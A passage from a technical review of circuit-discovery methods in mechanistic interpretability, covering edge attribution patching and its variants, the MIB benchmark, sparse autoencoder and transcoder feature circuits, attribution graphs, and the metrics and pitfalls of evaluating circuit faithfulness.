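With enough steps, EAP-IG would be exact in every row, but only because the example has a single activation. In a network, many activations change together as the prompts blend, so EAP-IG isn't guaranteed to be exact for individual edges, however many steps it uses.

RelP takes as much compute as EAP and can be far more accurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large over 100 IOI prompts, and found a correlation of 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the gradient estimate. Despite this accuracy, RelP is not interchangeable with EAP-IG. Li and Subramani found a Jaccard index of only 0.23 between the two methods' component-level circuits for the same task.

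### Learning a mask over the edges

All these methods estimate the effect of changing one edge while the others stay clean, so even a perfect estimate would miss redundancy. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the name movers of the IOI circuit. Patching the primary name movers had an effect of only 0.14 because their backups compensated, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. Holding some later components at their original values limited this compensation and reversed the order, with effects of 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

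Mask learning searches for a set of edges that works as a whole. Each edge *e* gets a number *mₑ* between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values, and training adjusts all the numbers together:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[m_e z_u + (1-m_e) z'_u\big], \qquad \min_{m}\; D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_e m_e$$

The first term of the objective preserves the model's behaviour, and the second pushes the mask's values towards zero. After training, the connections whose values are above a cut-off form the circuit. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a variant called uniform gradient sampling, but it needed too much memory for the two largest of their four models.

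Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, draws random sets of attention heads and patches all the heads in each set together. It then makes heads from the more influential sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, which reveals the heads' joint effects, and shrink during training to separate the effects of individual heads.

### From scores to a circuit

A list of scores is not yet a circuit. The usual procedure has four steps.

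1. Average each edge's score over all prompt pairs.
2. Rank the edges by the absolute value of the average.
3. Keep a chosen number of edges from the top of the ranking.
4. Remove every component that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left, together with its remaining edges, and repeat until none remain.

Averaging scores across prompts can hide an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Ranking by absolute value keeps edges that make the right answer less likely, such as those of the negative name movers. A ranking by positive scores alone would drop these edges.

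To choose a circuit size, Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges and looked for small ones that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They also replaced the plain ranking with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits. The search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the strongest edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

The last step can remove many edges. A component without incoming edges receives only corrupted information, so it contributes nothing. On subject-verb agreement, this step eliminated EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely and reduced its 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. EAP-IG's 1,000-edge circuit kept 916.

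### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

To compare methods without depending on one choice of size, Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (the ARC dataset, in an easy and a challenge set) in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. MIB replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations and computes the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

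$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{model}) - M(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

*M*(∅) is the score with every edge corrupted, and *k* is the fraction of edges kept. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the model, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

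The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues. The Llama averages cover IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice and both ARC sets, and come from Arora and colleagues, who added RelP.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
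| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| RelP | – | – | – | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG performs best on average over both measures, and *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default. On CMD alone, its lead over plain EAP is small and depends on the task. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, which is more surprising because EAP and EAP-IG are approximations of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts because the method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

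EAP's score also depends on whether its search replaces activations in the same way as the evaluation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03 when it used corrupted activations, as the benchmark does, but 0.29 when it used averages.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest improvements from a competition. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask initialised with EAP-IG. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 but left CMD at 0.03. Another team resampled the prompts, discarded edges whose scores changed sign, and replaced greedy selection with an optimisation procedure. Compared with EAP-IG, this lowered CMD on IOI in Qwen from 0.02 to 0.01 but raised it on multiple choice in Llama from 0.14 to 0.45.

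The newest entries learn their rankings. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains attribution scores on all 12 of MIB's task-model pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner achieved a better CMD than the circuits released for *Matryoshka attribution*. On IOI in GPT-2 small, *Matryoshka attribution* finds circuits whose logit difference substantially exceeds the full model's. This raises their CPR but worsens their CMD, so methods can rank differently on the two measures.

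### Conflicting results for EAP-IG

Makou and colleagues got much worse results from EAP-IG when they tested it on literal copying. They kept only the selected edges and matched the size of ACDC's circuits. In Pythia models larger than 160M parameters, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. They attribute this to ranking edges independently, which can select pieces that do not connect into a working circuit.

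MIB does not directly contradict this, because Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC. MIB also gives small circuits little weight. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges count as much as those with 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking succeeds. A method that recovered nothing with fewer than 5% of the edges and everything with more would have a CMD of 0.05. The circuits Makou and colleagues selected for these larger models had between 2.6% and 9.4% of the edges, so a failure at those sizes could barely affect the benchmark score.

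Circuit size cannot fully explain the difference, because EAP-IG's CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Llama is too low for even small circuits to have failed badly. The copying test is also harder, since the circuit has to rank the right token above the entire vocabulary, while MIB compares the logits of only two answers. The method of selecting connections may matter too, if a plain ranking left gaps that a greedy search would have avoided. No published comparison separates these factors, so a good MIB score is not enough evidence that a small EAP-IG circuit can do its task.

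Syed and colleagues also combined the two approaches. On the documentation task, they used EAP to discard most edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the published circuit better than EAP alone.

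## Circuits made of neurons and learned features

A circuit of whole heads and MLP blocks shows which parts of the model depend on each other, but not what information passes between them. GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP blocks, and each contributes to many tasks, so learning that one block matters for the greater-than task explains little about how the model compares years.

Neurons are smaller than heads and MLP blocks, but Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that all three are generally polysemantic, meaning that each one serves several unrelated functions. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

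Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but three can lie 120 degrees apart. Activating one of the three with strength 1 produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. A threshold at zero removes these false readings, so a model can store three features in two dimensions. However, when two features are active together with strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time, and spaces with hundreds of dimensions can hold very many such features.

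### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions in the activation space, researchers can try to learn those directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is its activation, **b** is a constant and **ε** is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the squared size of **ε** plus a penalty on the feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features for 512-dimensional vectors, and **ε** still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

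An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies to circuits, reads the block's input and predicts its output:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

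ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature reads from the residual stream through one fixed vector and writes to it through another, so its direct effect on a later feature is easy to calculate. With SAEs, the same calculation has to account for the nonlinear MLP block between the two features.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) warns that a transcoder, which models a computation rather than a representation as an SAE does, can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's own.

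### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues built their circuits from SAE features. They decomposed the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each feature at each token position as a node. They also made each SAE error a node, so that the decomposed model computed exactly what the original did. They estimated each node's effect on the answer using integrated gradients with ten steps, and kept the nodes and edges above chosen thresholds.

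They tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because one error node can carry much more information than one neuron. When they removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance fell severely. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early features tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

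The circuit they interpreted by hand was for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". One of its two paths detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verb forms. The other also detects the end of the relative clause and carries the number information there. To keep the annotation manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and this circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

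A second experiment gives better evidence that people can use the features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then ablated the features that a person had identified as related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

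### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at the AI company Anthropic for tracing one answer to one prompt. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

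$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}_{\ell'}$$

where **a** contains the feature activations at each layer. Separate transcoders for each layer often learn the same feature many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

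Replacing all MLP blocks with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

Since this is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error node wherever the CLT's output differs from the real MLP output, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the activations and logits match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

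Freezing also makes the interactions between features linear, apart from each feature's own activation threshold. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *aₛ* is the source's activation and *w* adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads that does not pass through another feature. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 2 to the target's input. The sum of all incoming edges gives the input to the target before its threshold. Tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits are the nodes of the resulting attribution graph.

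Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute edge weights and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If *A* is now the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the graph's nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes. Completeness measures how much of the input to influential nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. On one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 for a graph with 27 nodes.

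The last step is to test the graph on the original model by suppressing or amplifying features and measuring what changes. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones.

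### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million features. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have inferred Texas first or memorised an association between the two cities.

The researchers labelled the features in the graph by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step inference exists alongside a shortcut.

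Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing that group made the model name something other than a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The substitution is the strongest of these tests. The intervention method holds features before a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph, which guarantees some agreement between features. It does not guarantee the final answer, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as the most important check.

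### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention is a major reason attribution graphs miss parts of a model's computation. The graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It cannot show why a head attended to the earlier "Sally", which is that the word before it was also "Aunt". This matching step defines an induction head, so attribution graphs miss the mechanism of the best-known circuit in language models.

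Error nodes can also stop researchers from tracing a circuit further. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors. By default, the graphs show only active features, so they miss cases where suppressing a feature produced the answer. Features may also be narrower than the concept of interest. For example, twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" had no active feature in common.

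Each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from five organisations, reproduced the method on small open models and describe its graphs as execution traces, not general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Better reconstruction also does not necessarily make a better circuit. In GPT-2, they found that adding a linear path to per-layer transcoders reduced reconstruction error, but features then usually explained less of the computation.

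### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raised a more basic objection in February 2026. Because a CLT feature can write to every later layer, an early feature can produce a late result directly and bypass the intermediate steps the model uses.

The paper demonstrates this in a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the parts of the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. A CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs, but it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and its second-layer features were never active. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps.

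The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9, or 3. If nine separate features each write one of those vectors, the lengths add up to 9. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating new ones later.

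The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different explanations for how the model recites the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them in an invented licence also shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT had no equivalent features, and its graph made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

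The paper acknowledges that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct, since nobody knows the true circuit. Per-layer transcoders are not a neutral standard either. Olah trained one on a network that computes absolute values, and it learned a special feature for a frequently repeated input, although the network processed that input in the same way as any other. Training the transcoder to match the network's response to small input changes largely removed the feature.

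One commenter on the paper argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that two algorithms can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another commenter said the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the training objective encourages such omissions and that more case studies were under way. A third commenter had tried a proposed remedy on Qwen 3, penalising each layer's vector separately, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

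Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that merging repeated features can hide real interactions. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph cannot show. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar discrepancy for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The known neurons promote different years depending on the starting year, but some of the most influential CLT features promoted large years almost regardless of it. One could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. These features came from a single prompt about 1711, so the choice of prompt may explain part of the difference.

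### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The case for learned features rests partly on the belief that neuron circuits are too large. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the block's hidden activations, which are more likely to have distinct functions because each passes through its own nonlinearity.

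They repeated the four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per task. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates. The hidden-activation circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when found with integrated gradients, but about the same size when found with RelP. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the logit difference, and ablating them removed almost all of it.

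The agreement result shows that few neurons matter, but it does not show that their wiring is simple, because even two hundred neurons can have a very large number of connections. When Arora and colleagues selected edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Claude, and changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The resemblance to Claude is striking, but it depends partly on manual selection by researchers who already knew which groups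 to look for.

Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but their baseline kept the most active neurons instead of those with the largest effect on the answer. The two results are therefore compatible.

### Comparing the units

The table compares the units using published examples. The sizes come from different tasks and models, so they indicate only the scale of each kind of circuit.

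| Unit | Example of circuit size | Interpretability | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 26 heads for IOI | Often several functions per unit | None |
| MLP neurons | About 200 for agreement | Some clear, many polysemantic | None |
| SAE features | Under 100 nodes for most of agreement | Rated above output coordinates by people | 1–15% of variance in Pythia-70M |
| CLT features | 55 nodes for one acronym | Scored above thresholded neurons by language models | 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

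To study how circuits change during training, researchers also need units they can match between checkpoints. Heads and neurons keep their place in the network, so they can be compared directly, although their function may have changed. Learned features are harder to match because a new dictionary trained at each checkpoint may divide the same concepts differently, while a single dictionary used throughout may become less accurate as the model's representations change. For one of the larger Pythia models, the first approach would require training dictionaries for up to 154 checkpoints and then matching their features. Any difference between the resulting circuits could come from the dictionaries or the model.

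## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

Every discovery method returns a set of edges, and even a random ranking would produce a circuit of the requested size, so researchers evaluate the finished circuit separately. They can ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether it still does the task. They can also ablate the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task, which often leads to a different conclusion about the circuit.

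### Five criteria

Let *F*(*S*) be the average logit difference when a researcher leaves only the components in *S* intact and ablates the rest. *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *G*∖*C* is everything outside the circuit. Three criteria are then ratios, each with an ideal value of 1:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(G)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{F(G)-F(G\setminus C)}{F(G)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(G)-F(G_{C\leftarrow s})}{F(G)-F_s(G)}$$

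The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is a faithfulness ratio. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency follow *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a study of subject-verb agreement. In the last formula, *s* is a prompt with the opposite answer, and *F*ₛ(*G*) is the model's score on it, still counted in favour of the original answer. *G* with the subscript *C* ← *s* is the model running on the original prompt with the circuit's activations taken from *s*. Sufficiency is 1 if swapping these activations changes the output as much as swapping the whole prompt. Yao and colleagues prefer sufficiency to faithfulness because it is hard to define what is outside the circuit when testing a single head.

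Wang and colleagues' other two criteria, completeness and minimality, involve removing a further set of components *K* from the circuit:

$$\text{complete:}\quad |F(C\setminus K)-F(G\setminus K)| \approx 0 \ \text{ for every } K\subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimal:}\quad \text{for every } v\in C, \text{ some } K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))| \text{ large}$$

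A circuit is complete if removing any set of its components affects it the same way as removing them from the full model. It is minimal if every component matters in at least one situation. Testing completeness fully would mean removing every subset of components, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can check only some of them.

A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another, as an invented example shows. Head A contributes 4 to the logit difference. Head B contributes 3 if A is ablated and nothing otherwise, and head D never contributes. On a prompt with the opposite answer, A contributes −4 and B still contributes nothing. With all three heads ablated, the logit difference is 0. An analyst proposes the circuit {A, D}, and a colleague proposes {A, B}.

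| Criterion | {A, D} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4/4 = 1, pass | 4/4 = 1, pass |
| Sufficiency | (4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 1, pass | (4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 1, pass |
| Necessity | (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25, fail | (4 − 0)/4 = 1, pass |
| Completeness, removing A | Circuit 0, model 3, fail | Circuit 3, model 3, pass |
| Minimality | Removing D never matters, fail | Removing B matters once A is gone, pass |

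Faithfulness and sufficiency do not distinguish the two circuits, although the first includes a component that contributes nothing and lacks an important one. B also shows why the definition of minimality includes *K*, because B's effect appears only after A is removed.

### Self-repair

Head B is modelled on the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for most of the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated for part of the loss, and they named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

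When ablating a single component has a small effect, the component may do little, or self-repair may have made up for its loss. In the example, ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 1, although A normally supplies all 4 points. Makou and colleagues note that such compensation can make many edges individually dispensable. Researchers can look for self-repair by ablating several components together, or by holding later components at their original values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for the IOI name movers.

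A low necessity score may mean that the analyst found the wrong circuit, or that they found the right one but the model has a second route to the answer. This backup route may contribute little until something else fails, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

### Matched random controls

Ablation can also make a circuit look more important than it is. Removing a tenth of a model's components usually harms it, whichever components they are. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a control, a random set of components from outside the circuit, and count only the extra damage:

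$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

The control is a random set of components with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a random set matched only on total size would consist almost entirely of heads. With matched controls, component-level circuits had clearly positive necessity on five of six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, ablating the circuit did little more damage than ablating the control, even though the circuit's components were largely the same from prompt to prompt.

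The result also depends on which parts of the model the random circuits are drawn from. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined published circuits for IOI, greater-than, induction and the completion of Python documentation. Removing any of the four did significantly more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit was no longer significantly more harmful.

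Shi and colleagues also found that for IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its corrupted value did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros instead. A likely reason is that replacing every activation with its corrupted value is the same as running the intact model on another prompt, while replacing only some of them mixes activations from two prompts. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

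### Formal tests of published circuits

The same study turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests.

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The test allows the circuit's share to lie between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
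- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
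| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |

The paper's main results list the documentation circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to its appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. Two circuits compiled into small transformers from known programs met all three criteria, which suggests that the tests are sound. The induction and documentation circuits come from toy models with two and four layers, and neither of the two circuits from GPT-2 small met any of the criteria.

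These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail the equivalence test completely. The independence test can detect a small amount of remaining information without showing that it matters. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it would classify head B in the example as unnecessary, and some of the edges it rejects in the IOI circuit may belong to backups. The passes also call for caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests when the data give no evidence against it, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

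Removing edges cumulatively, starting with the least important, gives more direct evidence that the circuits contain more edges than they need. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

### How the evaluation changes the score

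All these results depend on how the researchers did the ablations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. They then took Wang and colleagues' procedure for evaluating the IOI circuit and varied it.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on IOI faithfulness |
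|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use corrupted activations instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the average logit differences | Much higher |

A circuit that scores above 100% prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it also departs from the model's behaviour. These scores came from the edge-level test with specific token positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had used this test, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

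Some of the disagreement arises because the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. One of the compiled transformers computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Corrupting that edge changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. This explains why corrupted activations did poorly on compiled transformers in Conmy and colleagues' tests, which used the reference circuits that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the ablation, all three discovery methods they tried recovered them perfectly.

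The same reasoning applies to IOI. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name at all, while mean ablation takes that decision as given. But differences in task do not justify every discrepancy in the table, because the score also changes with the number of prompts in an average and the order of averaging and dividing, neither of which changes the task.

### Failures on individual prompts

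An average can also hide large differences between prompts. For IOI, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. They suspect that the circuit's average is good partly because very high and very low scores cancel out.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers a more benign explanation for the extreme scores. Let *Q* be the change in the measure of success when the input goes from the corrupted to the clean prompt. The study measures unfaithfulness as

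$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{model}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}$$

If the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero, and even a modest error produces an enormous score. Here are two invented prompts on which the circuit is wrong by the same amount:

| Prompt | *Q* of the model | *Q* of the circuit | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
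|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 20 |

The average unfaithfulness is 10.1, which suggests that the circuit is useless. Adding up the values of *Q* before dividing gives (1.01 − 0.61)/1.01, or about 0.4. The study recommends the second calculation because it gives less weight to prompts on which the model does little.

Its evidence comes from three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In one set of agreement prompts, unfaithfulness reached about 20 on one prompt but was low on most of the others. Averaging over prompts during the search could not have caused this, because each prompt had its own circuit. Unfaithfulness was highest where the model's *Q* was near zero, although the unnormalised difference was usually smaller there. On the greater-than task, that difference first rose and then fell as *Q* increased.

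Scores for single prompts also change erratically with circuit size. On the same agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits. A small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, so a good score on a single prompt is no more informative than a bad one.

This explanation covers the extreme percentages, but small denominators are not the only reason for low percentages on weak prompts. According to the study, when the model responds weakly, its most important edges lose more of their influence than the many minor ones, so a circuit of fixed size does capture a smaller share of the response. Adding before dividing also allows errors to cancel. A circuit with *Q* values of 2 and 0 on two prompts where the model has 1 and 1 would get a perfect score, which is the kind of balancing that worried Miller and colleagues.

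Third, circuits also fail badly on a measure without a denominator. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, calculated the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, a divergence of 7 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about one in a thousand. The table shows their results for pairs matched as in the original datasets.

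| Circuit | Mean | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

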